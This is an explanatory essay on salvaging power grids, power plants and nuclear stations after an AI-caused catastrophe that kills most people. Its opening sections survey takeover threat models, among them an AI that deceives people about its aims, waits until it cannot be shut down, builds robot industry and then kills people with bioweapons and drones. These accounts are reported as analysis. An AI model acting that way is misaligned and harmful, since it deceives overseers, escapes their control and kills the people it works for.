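# Salvaging intact infrastructure after an AI catastrophe kills most people

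## How an AI catastrophe could leave cities empty but standing

Researchers who warn of an AI catastrophe mostly worry that people could use a very capable AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes both possibilities. Either could lead to an engineered pandemic, which would kill people without damaging power stations, tractors or chip factories. Depopulation here means the death of most people within a short time, with some survivors. The practical question is what those survivors could do with the equipment left by a civilisation many times their number.

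No such catastrophe has happened, so the evidence comes from smaller cases that partly resemble it: blackouts, evacuated towns, cyberattacks on factories, companies whose engineers left, and shrinking societies studied by archaeologists.

Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe. Guesses collected by Axios in September 2026 range from AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10 to 20% and calls any such number a wild guess. Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean collapse or loss of control, so the figures are not all estimates of the same outcome. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on keeping these outcomes separate. People live all over the planet in very different circumstances,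 so evidence that AI could bring down a society does not show that it could kill everyone in it. Salvage becomes relevant if a society collapses but some people survive.

### Why a pandemic leaves more behind than a nuclear war

Nuclear war would leave survivors much less to salvage than a pandemic would. It destroys buildings and power lines as well as people, and the smoke may cool the climate. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether a collapse of civilisation could lead to extinction, cites models of a war between the United States and Russia in which temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the Southern. The cold would last one to ten years, and during the worst of it ordinary farming would be impossible in most of the Northern Hemisphere. Survivors of a pandemic would have normal weather and fields already under cultivation.

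The number of survivors could still be very small. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, described an analysis he did with two colleagues. They judged that using all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably not cause extinction, but they took pandemics more seriously. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A designed combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, though the attacker would have difficulty reaching communities that isolated themselves.

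The infrastructure might be only partly intact, though. An attacker might use nuclear weapons alongside the pathogens, or disable infrastructure with a cyberattack first, in which case the machines would look undamaged but not start.

### Three versions of the scenario

What survivors find depends heavily on what becomes of the AI.

The AI may stop working soon after the deaths. This could happen if it was only a tool, say for a group that wanted help with a pathogen, or if it ran in data centres that failed once their staff were dead. The survivors then have no competition for the power stations and warehouses, and their main obstacles are decay and ignorance.

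The AI may instead keep running on machines and power lines that people built and used to maintain. Survivors could still salvage whatever the AI did not need or could not guard. They might even have some bargaining power, because an AI without robots could use anyone who can repair a transformer. This arrangement looks unstable, because either the hardware wears out and the AI stops, or the AI acquires the means to replace the hardware.

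The AI may instead have rebuilt industry for its own use before anyone died. Ajeya Cotra calls AI systems self-sufficient if they have enough machinery to maintain and copy themselves even if every human died. AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast, gives the fullest picture of this. Its AI could attempt a coup at the end of 2027 but waits because people could probably still shut it down. By the end of 2028, factories under its direction make a million robots a month. By early 2030, the robot economy has filled the zones that governments set aside for it and large parts of the ocean. The AI starts killing people only after this expansion. In a passage quoted in Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025), it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed until they have infected nearly everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and uses drones to hunt down the few people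 left in bunkers and submarines.

Survivors could salvage the most if the AI stopped running after the catastrophe. If it kept running, they would have to compete with it for whatever was left. An AI that had rebuilt industry would probably leave nothing, because it could kill the remaining survivors and would have its own uses for the materials.

### Whether the AI would outlive its victims

How much the salvage question matters depends on which of these versions is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". The research group AI Impacts considered what would happen after such a sudden loss of everyone and concluded that the AI would not survive either.

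The argument is that an AI would destroy the system that sustains it if it killed the people who keep that system running. Data centres draw electricity from an external grid whose power plants are run by people, and countless parts break and need replacements that other people make. The graphics processors that AI runs on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, with a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world. Much of those firms' knowledge is in the heads of their engineers, who learned it by apprenticeship, and rival organisations have struggled to copy it.

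AI Impacts then takes up four objections:

- The AI might work out how to do everything itself. Perhaps, but until it had tried, it would be staking its future on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as human ones would help less than one might think, since most people have perfectly good hands and still find particular trades hard to learn.
- It might test the skills beforehand. People would find it far easier to notice an AI making semiconductors or running its own grid than to notice that it was deceiving them about its aims.
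- It might enslave or persuade the people who have the skills. It would then need the cooperation of all of them, in many countries, which is harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing.
- It might not mind dying. The usual case for expecting an AI to seize power assumes that it has long-term goals, and those goals need it to survive. An AI without them has less reason to kill everyone in the first place, although murder-suicide does occur among humans and the post does not rule it out.

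One reader replied that the post never looks at the problem from the AI's side. If an AI needs people for a while, the interesting question is how long. The reader wrote that the post overstates the AI's problems because it doesn't try to solve them, and so misses "obvious partial mitigations". The reader gave no examples, but an AI could stockpile processors, run a fraction of the existing ones and keep the rest as spares, or keep a few thousand technicians alive. None of these would make it self-sufficient, but each would extend the limit of five to seven years, and every added year weakens the argument from hardware lifetimes.

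Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares hold that a capable AI would leave no survivors. They give the supply-chain argument little weight because they think such an AI would secure its supply chain first. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two reasons for the killing. The first is that an AI whose goals have nothing to do with human welfare, and which can serve those goals better with more resources, can take both the sun's energy and the energy in living things. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he described human death in such a case as a side effect. The second reason is strategic. People who have built one superintelligence could build another that might rival the first, and killing them is probably easier than securing everything against whatever they build next.

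In this view, the AI builds robots before it kills people. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI could do this without miraculous technology. The AI takes power in one country through human puppets and builds robots there that build more robots, some of them humanoid so that they can operate human machinery. Chip factories are the hard part, and the whole effort might take about a year. The AI then attacks with pathogens, nuclear strikes and drone swarms. Isolated communities do not change the outcome for long. Vermeer had counted the need for follow-up attacks as an obstacle to extinction, but Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* answers that an AI in lasting control could come back for the survivors at any time.

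Others find this too certain. Buterin objects that only the attacker gets the benefits of AI in this story. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, points out that keeping humans alive would delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a year, and probably by less than a month. The AI would give up well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival would be enough reason to spare people. Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of all people in expectation, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort, and a commenter who follows the same reasoning puts the chance that an AI would care even slightly about human survival at no more than 10 to 15%.

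Both camps accept that an AI which still depends on people cannot safely kill them all. They disagree about whether a dangerous AI would act while it still depended on them. If it would always wait, an AI's plan could leave cities empty and machines idle only if the plan failed. Redwood Research's notes give reasons to expect failures: a weaker AI has more need to kill large numbers of people to win, an unsuccessful bid for power may kill many, and if there are many rogue AIs, one of them is more likely to gain from a pandemic. People could also cause such a catastrophe by misusing AI, without any plan on the AI's part. Salvage is therefore mostly relevant to catastrophes in which the AI was too weak to run the world without people, or in which people were in charge throughout.

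### How many survivors, and how long the leftovers last

Rodriguez studied three cases. In Case 1, half the population dies, about 4 billion people survive, and roads, bridges and power lines are undamaged. In Case 2, 90% die and 800 million survive, with major damage to infrastructure and a nuclear winter. In Case 3, 99.99% die and 800,000 survive, again with infrastructure damage and cooling. She thinks extinction is exceedingly unlikely in Case 1, very unlikely in Case 2 and fairly unlikely in Case 3. She thinks it becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors.

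A severe pandemic could combine the death toll of Case 2 or Case 3 with the undamaged roads and ordinary climate of Case 1, so it does not quite fit any of the three. Survivors ought to do better than she estimates for the same number of deaths, although fear of infection might keep groups apart for years.

Survivors could live on leftover goods for a time, which Rodriguez calls a grace period, an idea she takes from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. From a rough count of food and other supplies, she estimates that it would last between one and ten years. Stocks would keep billions of people alive for only some months to a year, but she expects violent competition to reduce the population to hundreds of millions or fewer, for whom the stocks might last a decade or more. For 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last fifty years and grain would last centuries,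 so how long they could rely on stocks would depend mainly on spoilage. She warns that her sources are poor, and her main estimate assumes that people eat the food before it spoils.

Fewer survivors therefore means a longer grace period, but also fewer people who know how to run anything. This trade-off applies to every system that survivors might want to use.

The experts Rodriguez consulted disagreed about whether the systems would fail at all. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government producing little or nothing for more than six months. Dartnell and several academics in a Princeton research group on systemic risk think collapse is likely at 50% deaths or even below. They argue that these systems run efficiently in normal times but have little margin for a large shock. Another expert told her that some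 resilience specialists expect the economy to fail once 40% of people are dead or not working, though she could find no written source for the figure. Most of those she spoke to thought that systems might fail across whole regions, but that a failure of all of them everywhere was exceedingly unlikely. Rodriguez agrees with the majority because she thinks 4 billion people would surely keep something running somewhere.

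Neither side offered her a model, so their disagreement rests on informed guesses. Her own reason also depends on the 4 billion, so it has little bearing on a world with 80 million people.

### Four uses, three sizes of group

Survivors can use a power station or factory in four ways. They can run it as built, run it at reduced scale (for example, using one turbine to supply one town), strip it for parts and materials, or learn from it, for example by dismantling a generator to see how to build one. Running it as built is the hardest, because every essential part must work and somebody must understand the whole system, whereas even a wrecked machine can be stripped for copper.

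How far up that scale survivors can go depends on how many of them work together. Consider groups of 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million people. A thousand is a large village, and also the top of the range Rodriguez gives for the smallest genetically viable population. A hundred thousand is a town with room for full-time specialists, and 10 million is more people than live in any American city. The death toll limits which of these sizes are possible. If 1% of 8 billion people survive, they could form at most eight groups of 10 million. If 0.01% survive, the 800,000 people left would be too few to form one.

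The number of survivors matters so much because of tacit knowledge, the skill that workers gain from practice and that manuals do not record. Rodriguez discusses the lost European expeditions that Joseph Henrich describes in *The Secret of Our Success*. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition, fit and well supplied, died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the facts that would have saved such expeditions and found almost all of them. This is encouraging for survivors who need food, although reading how to light a fire without matches is not the same as being able to do it. It is less encouraging for industry. AI Impacts notes that other organisations have found chip-makers' knowledge difficult to copy.

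The fewer people survive, the more likely it is that nobody left knows how to restart a particular plant. Suppose twenty people know how, and each has the same independent chance of surviving. If half of all people survive, at least one of the twenty almost certainly does. The chance falls to 88% if 10% of people survive, and to 18% if 1% do. Any survivor would also have to be within reach, willing to help, and able to do alone work that used to take a whole shift of workers.

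### The equipment each survivor would inherit

Objects last longer than the people who understood them, and simple arithmetic gives a first idea of how long. Define the decay rate as the share of a stock of equipment or buildings that becomes unusable each year, and write it *d*. Let *s* be the share of people who survive. On the day after the deaths each survivor has 1/*s* times as much equipment as before, which is a hundred times as much if 1% survive. After *t* years of steady decay without replacement, the ratio has fallen to e^(−*dt*)/*s*. It is back at 1, the old level of equipment per person, when

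*t* = ln(1/*s*) / *d*

For 1% survival, this gives 92 years at 5% decay and 31 years at 15%. If half the people survive, with 5% decay, the surplus is gone in 14 years. (If decay compounds once a year, the first two times are slightly shorter, at 90 and 28 years.) Because of the logarithm, the death toll affects the time less than the decay rate does. Going from 1% survival to 0.01% leaves a hundred times fewer people but only doubles the time, while doubling the decay rate halves it.

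The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) is the closest thing to a standard source for real rates, which it needs to value the country's capital. The table applies the formula to some of the BEA's figures.

| Type of asset | BEA rate per year | Years, 50% survive | Years, 10% survive | Years, 1% survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New houses (one to four homes) | 1.1% | 61 | 202 | 404 |
| Factory buildings | 3.1% | 22 | 73 | 147 |
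| Electrical transmission and distribution gear | 5.0% | 14 | 46 | 92 |
| Steam engines and turbines | 5.2% | 13 | 45 | 89 |
| Machinery for making electronics | 11.8% | 6 | 20 | 39 |
| Farm tractors | 14.5% | 5 | 16 | 32 |
| Internal combustion engines | 20.6% | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Buildings outlast heavy electrical equipment, which outlasts anything with an engine or fine electronics. This order is plausible, but the numbers of years are much less reliable because BEA designed its rates for another purpose.

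BEA measures how much an asset's price falls as it ages. It uses resale prices where it can, and it has good ones for tractors and factory buildings but none for transmission gear. It got the 5% by dividing a default factor of 1.65, an average inferred from other kinds of equipment, by an assumed service life of 33 years. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which works from the same data, warns that loss of value differs from physical deterioration, and that in its model an asset's value falls faster than its condition in the early years. Dror Poleg, who used BEA's accounts to compute averages for 2024 (13.7% for equipment, 2.8% for structures), also cautions that they are not observed failure rates.

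Price-based depreciation rates could understate or overstate how quickly abandoned goods would lose their usefulness. The prices of used machines reflect their owners' oiling and repairs, so the rates assume upkeep, and real decay would be faster without it. A house whose roof nobody mends will not lose a steady 1.1% a year. But prices also fall when something better comes on the market. BEA depreciates packaged software at 55% a year, even though software does not wear out. Survivors with no newer model to buy can ignore obsolescence, so for them the rates are too high. It is hard to predict which error is larger for a given machine.

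The formula also leaves out births. If the surviving population grows at a rate *g*, the divisor becomes *d* + *g*, and growth of 1% a year shortens the 92 years to 77. The formula also assumes equipment is divided evenly among survivors, who may live nowhere near it.

Its largest omission is whether the objects it counts would work together and whether survivors could operate them. A hundred times as many transformers per head would not supply a hundred times as much electricity, because a grid hardly works unless its parts are connected, and somebody has to operate it. The calculation gives 92 years whether or not any survivor has ever worked in a substation.

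## The electricity grid without its operators

The 92-year figure for transmission gear applies to the equipment itself, and electricity would stop flowing through most of it much sooner. A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to generate electricity as people use it. If nobody keeps supply and demand balanced, the grid eventually shuts down with nearly all its machinery in working order. Survivors would then have to restart part of it or live without grid power.

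### Why supply has to match demand

Most power stations make electricity by spinning a generator, and all the large generators on a grid turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, which is 50 cycles per second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, which slow down. If customers draw less, the machines speed up.

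How fast this happens depends on the grid's inertia constant, *H*, which is the energy of the spinning machines divided by the power they can generate. An *H* of 5 seconds means that the machines hold as much energy as they generate in five seconds at full output. That energy rises with the square of their speed, so machines that slow by 1% give up about 2% of it. This is where the 2 comes from in the formula for the initial rate at which frequency changes:

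rate of change = *f*₀ · Δ*P* / (2*H*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency and Δ*P* is the imbalance as a share of the system's capacity. A 10% shortage on a 50 Hz grid with an *H* of 5 seconds gives 50 × 0.1 / 10, so the frequency falls by 0.5 Hz per second. It would reach 48 Hz, which is dangerously low, in four seconds.

No human operator can react that fast, so the first responses are automatic. Governors on the turbines let in more steam or water. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off blocks of customers (load shedding). If that fails, other relays disconnect the generators before the low speed damages them.

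Solar panels and many wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and add no inertia unless someone sets them up to do so. *2025-April-28*, a set of notes on a Polytechnic University of Valencia site, gives 5 to 6 seconds as the traditional value of the inertia constant *H* and less than 2 seconds for Spain. With *H* at 2 seconds, the same 10% shortage makes the frequency fall by 1.25 Hz per second and reach 48 Hz in 1.6 seconds.

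### What would fail first

A pandemic kills over weeks, so demand would fall slowly as factories and offices closed, and the generators' governors can handle a slow fall. Voltage is harder to control because it rises at the far end of a long, lightly loaded line. Operators correct this by switching in reactors (large coils that pull the voltage down) or by having generators absorb reactive power, the power that flows back and forth to sustain the fields around lines and machines. If most of a country's people had died, many of its lines would be lightly loaded and few people would be left to switch in the reactors.

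Faults would also accumulate. When lightning or a falling tree hits a line, relays disconnect it. Operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one line or plant, and after each loss they rearrange the flows so that it can survive another. Without operators, nobody would restore that margin, so the grid might survive the first fault and collapse at the second or third.

Fuel shortages would take longer to stop power plants. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025), a study of whether the United States could feed itself if every crop died, includes estimates of what isolated survivors would need to run a power plant. A typical US coal plant has about 40 days of coal on site, though workers still have to move it from the pile to the boiler. Nuclear plants refuel every 18 to 24 months. Gas plants depend on pipelines with compressor stations, some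 of which run on electricity.

### Days, weeks or months

In an online discussion of an AI's survival, the AI researcher Nikola Jurkovic and the essayist Gwern disagreed about how long the power would last with nobody alive. Jurkovic made much the same argument as AI Impacts but expected the electricity to fail "soon" after the deaths, which he later said meant days or weeks. Gwern replied that nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run unattended for weeks or months. He added that an AI could operate much of the grid itself or shut it down in an orderly way, and would need only one working site, such as a data centre wired directly to a nuclear plant. Jurkovic accepted that months were plausible.

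As a claim about fuel, Gwern's answer holds up well. A reactor that refuelled last month has enough for more than a year, and a dam needs only its river. But a plant connected to a grid also needs the grid to take its power. If the lines around it fail, the turbine suddenly has nothing to push against, and the protection systems usually shut the plant down. (A reactor then still needs cooling, which the next section covers.)

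The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how fast a grid can fail even with every operator at work and no shortage of fuel. Calculations that morning had found that the grid could withstand the loss of any single element. According to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), power and voltage began to oscillate at about 12:03. Operators cut exports to France and connected more lines in southern Spain, but these measures also raised the voltage. Small solar and wind installations began dropping out at about 12:32. Then a transformer in Granada tripped, and within about 20 seconds Spain had lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation, about 8% of the peninsula's demand.

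In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, high voltage made power plants disconnect, and each disconnection raised the voltage further. The frequency fell below 48 Hz, load shedding came too late, and the lines to France disconnected. More than 50 million people lost power in less than 90 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

It took an expert panel of 49 members about ten months to explain those 90 seconds. Their findings, which ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarises (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators), name no single cause. The trade publication Digital Substation describes the main faults:

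- Most renewable plants in Spain used a fixed setting that did not respond to voltage, and several conventional generators failed to absorb or supply as much reactive power as they should have.
- Staff switched the reactors by hand, which was too slow.
- Spanish rules let the main network run at up to 435 kilovolts, where the European range ends at 420, so there was little room left before relays tripped.
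- At least ten plants disconnected when the rules required them to stay on.

Two of these faults are directly relevant to depopulation. One would expect high voltage on a grid with too few customers, and reactors that need a person to switch them would be useless with no operators.

Operators still seem to matter, even though they did not prevent the blackout that day and their own measures made the voltage problem worse. Europe had gone more than twenty years without a blackout so severe, while operators corrected faults every day.

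Nobody has ever left a national grid unattended, so any estimate of how long one would run is an inference. Jurkovic's estimate of days or weeks seems about right for a whole grid without operators, though calm weather might extend that. Gwern's estimate of months is plausible for a single plant that supplies its own neighbourhood. The longer life of a single plant would help human survivors as much as it would help an AI, because they too need only one working site. If some operators are still alive as the grid weakens, they could disconnect a plant and a nearby town from it while both still have power, which is far easier than restarting them later.

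### Restarting a dead grid

Engineers call a restart from total shutdown, without outside electricity, a black start. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Crews open the switches around the dead network, so that the first generator does not have to supply a whole city at once.
2. They start a plant that needs little power to get going. A large coal or nuclear plant needs many megawatts for its pumps and fans before it can generate anything. A hydro plant needs only enough to open its water gates and magnetise its generator, which batteries or a small diesel engine can provide.
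3. They energise one line from that plant and keep its voltage from rising too high.
4. They connect customers in small blocks. On a 100-megawatt generator with an *H* of 5 seconds, a 5-megawatt block makes the frequency fall at first by 0.25 Hz per second. After a long outage, fridges and heaters all switch on together, so a block draws more than it used to.
5. They send power to a larger plant so that it can start its own pumps and fans.
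6. They join the separate powered areas, or islands, after matching their frequency, voltage and timing. Closing the switch at the wrong moment can wreck a generator.

Restarting a grid after a total shutdown, called a black start, requires people at different sites to talk to each other throughout. It also requires batteries to power the relays and switches in each substation, and these usually last for hours after the grid fails. Survivors who tried a black start months later would first have to recharge those batteries with portable generators or replace them.

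Spain had outside help within minutes. A line from France was live again at 12:44 and the link with Morocco at 13:04. ENTSO-E's *Grid incident in the power systems of Spain and Portugal* (2025) credits the early progress to those connections and to hydro plants. Eight electrical islands were running by 15:30, although some first attempts failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Enlit reported that only a fifth of demand was back at about 19:30. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had all its substations live by 04:00 the next morning and 99.95% of demand restored by 07:00.

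Portugal relied more on its own plants, so it is the better guide for survivors. It used a gas plant at Tapada do Outeiro and a hydro plant at Castelo de Bode, according to Industrial News' *Power being restored to Portugal and Spain*. The timeline in *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* shows the first of Portugal's black-start plants running at 16:11, more than three and a half hours after the collapse, and the second at 17:26. A line to Spain was back at 18:36, and the whole transmission system at 00:22.

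These times of 12 and 16 hours are close to the best case. Control room staff at three national operators followed prepared plans, with crews at the plants, stored fuel and a live neighbouring grid. Even so, some equipment did not start when needed, and the expert panel wants black-start tests every three years. But the speed of recovery confirms that a collapse leaves the equipment largely undamaged.

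Manual fallback means running an automated process by hand when its computers are unavailable. Ukrainian power crews used it in December 2015, after attackers broke into the computers of three regional distribution companies, opened switches at about 30 substations and cut off roughly 225,000 customers. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled the devices that linked the control rooms to the substations. Crews drove out and closed the switches by hand, and power was back within one to six hours.

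This is encouraging for survivors of a catastrophe that began with a cyberattack, because a substation may still work after its control software has failed. But the Ukrainian crews knew their substations, and the high-voltage grid that fed them was still live. Survivors who close a switch will restore supply only if someone is still generating power to feed the substation.

### Workers, fuel and spare parts

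Richards divided the number of workers in each branch of the US industry by the number of plants, which gives averages of 50 workers for a gas plant, 58 for hydro, 451 for coal and 1,792 for nuclear. The nuclear average is too high because Richards counts 31 plants, while the official count from the US Energy Information Administration is 54. Using 54 plants lowers the average to about 1,030 workers, and lowers the number of people one plant could supply at today's US rate of use from Richards' 2 million to about 1.1 million. Richards' count of 909 hydro plants also looks low. The official figure is about 1,450, which would lower the average to 37 workers.

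Stored fuel would last for many years if survivors had only one plant to run. Richards estimates that US coal stocks could supply a typical coal plant for 17 to 31 years. The estimate for gas is 45 to 102 years, but it contains an arithmetic error. At 0.21 cubic metres per kilowatt-hour, a plant that generates 2.1 terawatt-hours a year burns about 0.44 billion cubic metres annually, not the 10 billion Richards gives. The gas stocks would therefore last one plant between 100 and 230 years. The coal and gas figures have little practical use, because the fuel is stored at sites all over the country and survivors could reach only a little of it.

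Richards is more pessimistic about how long parts last. The paper gives average service lives of two years for a main generator's stator (the fixed windings where the current is generated), three for a unit transformer, four for a circuit breaker and five for a motor. If these figures were right, survivors cut off from factories would lose most power plants within a few years. The paper attributes them to "an OSTI report", from the US Department of Energy's archive of technical papers, but gives no title in the text, so it is unclear what they originally measured.

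Engineering sources give lifetimes more than ten times as long. CIGRE's *Inventory of main maintenance interventions on nuclear power plant turbo generators* puts the design life of these generators at about 30 years. In *Generator Rehabilitation*, the US Army Corps of Engineers notes that generators often run for more than 200,000 hours, equivalent to about 23 years of continuous operation, before their windings begin to fail. Water Power Magazine's *Life-span of new electro-mechanical equipment in years* lists 40 years for a hydro generator and 50 for the transformer that connects it to the grid. EPRI's *Generic guidelines for the life extension of plant electrical equipment* gives 30 years as the traditional design life of a whole fossil-fuel plant.

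Richards' other figures also make it hard to believe that a stator needs replacing every two years. The average US coal plant is 39 years old, so it would be on about its twentieth stator, and each new one would have taken 8 to 18 months to procure. The listed replacement intervals may actually be the intervals between overhauls. Richards suspected that the replacement schedules might be stricter than necessary, and wanted to ask an expert.

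The case against running a power plant is weaker without the two-year figure for stator life, but some of it remains. The longer lifespans depend on regular maintenance, spare parts and qualified staff. Water Power Magazine also gives only 20 years for control systems, voltage regulators, protection relays and batteries, so the electronics would probably fail before the heavy machinery. Survivors could take replacements from idle plants if the parts fit. Large transformers would be especially hard to replace because they are often custom-made for one site and can weigh hundreds of tonnes. Even in 2025, buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, according to a survey cited in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*.

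The closest precedents Richards found are discouraging. Some US military bases needed more than a week to start their backup generators after losing grid power, and a reactor at an Arctic base failed so often that it closed early.

### What each group could keep running

Survivors who cannot restore a national grid could still try island operation, running a plant and its customers as a small, separate grid. The table compares the workforce of an average US plant with the number of people from that branch of the industry expected in a group of survivors. It assumes survivors are a random sample of 335 million Americans and uses the official count of nuclear plants.

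| Plant type | Workers at one plant | Expected in a group of 1,000 | In 100,000 | In 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 50 | 0.1 | 13 | 1,260 |
| Hydro | 58 | 0.2 | 16 | 1,580 |
| Coal | 451 | 0.2 | 21 | 2,110 |
| Nuclear | 1,030 | 0.2 | 17 | 1,660 |

A group of 1,000 survivors would have about one person from the electricity industry, which employs some 378,000 Americans, and about a third of such groups would have nobody from it. Most power plants would also be far too big for the group. At today's US rate of use, 1,000 people need about 1.5 megawatts, while an average coal plant produces about 600, and no large boiler can run steadily at a quarter of one percent of its usual output. A small hydro station is the realistic choice. The group would do better to strip the other plants for copper, cable and batteries, or to study them.

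A town of 100,000 would need about 150 megawatts at the same rate, and much less if it did without heavy industry. One gas plant or a handful of hydro plants would be enough. A dozen people with the right experience could train others, although few of the dozen would know the particular plant. Hydro is the safer choice because a gas plant depends on a pipeline that somebody else would have to keep running. To generate 150 megawatts from coal, the town would have to move about 1,800 tonnes a day. If it used a tenth as much electricity, the coal pile at a typical plant would last about four years, but the demand would again be too small for the boiler.

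A small island is also harder to keep stable than a national grid. Switching on 10 megawatts of factory motors would have added about 0.03% to demand in Spain and Portugal on the day of the blackout. On a 100-megawatt island it would add 10%, enough to make the frequency fall by 0.5 Hz per second. The town would therefore have to start large machines one at a time. It would also have to keep at least two generators running, because if its only generator tripped, it would need another black start.

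Portugal has about 10 million people, and demand there was 5,900 megawatts when the grid failed. A group of 10 million survivors could run a regional grid with gas, hydro and some coal plants, and would include about 11,000 people from the electricity industry. It might have enough nuclear workers for one plant, though they would come from dozens of different ones. The group could probably carry out a black start and repair much of what broke, taking parts from the idle plants around it. But 10 million is 3% of the US population. If only 1% survived, 3.4 million people would be scattered across the entire country.

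## Nuclear power stations and stored spent fuel

A nuclear station can run for a long time without new fuel, which could make it seem the best power plant for survivors to take over, but it becomes dangerous if everyone leaves. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor stops, and staff or cooling systems must remove that heat, whereas a coal plant without staff simply cools down.

### Why fuel stays hot after shutdown

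A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing the neutrons that sustain it. If instruments detect a serious fault, the rods enter the core without any action by an operator, and the chain reaction ends within seconds.

The fragments of the split atoms are radioactive, however, and they release heat as they decay. Nobody can switch off this decay heat. According to *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026), it amounts to 6 to 7% of a reactor's power. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts (MW) of heat, enough to generate about 1,000 MW of electricity, the decay heat is 180 to 210 MW.

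Engineers often estimate how fast the heat declines with the Way-Wigner approximation:

*P* = 0.066 · *P*₀ · [*t*^(−0.2) − (*t* + *t*₀)^(−0.2)]

Here *P*₀ is the reactor's thermal power before shutdown, *t* is the time since shutdown and *t*₀ is how long the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a 3,000 MW reactor that stopped a day ago after running for a year, *t* is 86,400 and *t*₀ is about 31.5 million, so the term in brackets is 0.103 − 0.032, or 0.071. Multiplying by 0.066 gives about 0.5% of full power, or 14 MW.

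Some textbooks use 0.0622 instead of 0.066, which gives 13 MW. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat*, formulas of this type overestimate decay heat, usually by less than a factor of two.

The table gives the formula's results for the same reactor. The last column shows how much water would boil away in a day if the heat stayed at that level and the water was already at 100°C.

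| Time since shutdown | Decay heat | Share of full power | Water boiled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 32 MW | 1.1% | 1,230 tonnes |
| 1 day | 14 MW | 0.5% | 540 tonnes |
| 1 week | 7.6 MW | 0.25% | 290 tonnes |
| 30 days | 4.2 MW | 0.14% | 160 tonnes |
| 1 year | 0.8 MW | 0.03% | 31 tonnes |
| 4 years | 0.2 MW | 0.007% | 8 tonnes |

The steep early fall in decay heat matters in a pandemic, which would kill over weeks. If operators shut their reactor down when their colleagues begin to fall ill, and keep it cool for a month, the survivors will have less than a third as much heat to remove as on the first day.

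### A station with nobody in it

If the operators leave a reactor running and the grid then fails, the reactor shuts down and diesel generators start within seconds to power the cooling pumps. US stations typically store about seven days of diesel, but the generators might stop sooner because they also need oil, clean filters and occasional repairs.

Batteries come next, and at most US stations they last four to eight hours. They power the instruments, the valves and the controls for a pump that runs on steam from the reactor's heat. Once the batteries are flat, that pump is likely to stop too. If it does, the water around the fuel boils away, the exposed fuel overheats, and its metal cladding reacts with steam to produce hydrogen, which can explode.

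The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) modelled this sequence in 2012 for two stations. At Surry in Virginia, fuel damage began about 16 hours after the loss of all grid and generator power if the batteries worked, and after about three hours if they failed immediately. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the corresponding times were about ten hours and one hour. These calculations start with a reactor that has just shut down. After a week on diesel power, the fuel gives off much less heat, so damage would take longer to begin. The fuel at an unattended US station would therefore probably begin to melt in the second week after the grid failed.

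Each station also has pools where used fuel cools under water, normally for at least five years. The pools need pumps to remove heat, even though they have no chain reaction to stop. For example, a pool might hold 1,500 tonnes of water at 30°C, with 900 tonnes of it above the fuel, and fuel that gives off 2 MW of heat. Without cooling, the water would start to boil after two and a half days, and the fuel would be exposed after two weeks. If workers had just moved a whole reactor core into the pool and the heat was 8 MW, the fuel would be exposed in less than four days. Exposed fuel can catch fire if it is hot enough, and pools usually lack containment as strong as a reactor's.

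Survivors could prevent this fairly easily if they knew about it. At 2 MW the pool loses about 76 tonnes of water a day, which a fire engine could replace in less than half an hour. Even a group of 1,000 people could manage that if they had fuel for the engine, a water source and a safe way to reach the pool.

Regulators have considered a long grid failure, but not one in which plants also lose their staff. Scott Burnell, a public affairs officer at the NRC, wrote that US plants could shut down safely after a solar storm or an electromagnetic pulse disrupted the grid. Shutting down safely is much easier than cooling fuel for months. In 2011 a citizen petitioned the NRC to consider emergency systems that would keep pools cool for two years after a grid failure. The agency later drafted a rule with measures for pool cooling, but many such measures would still need a crew.

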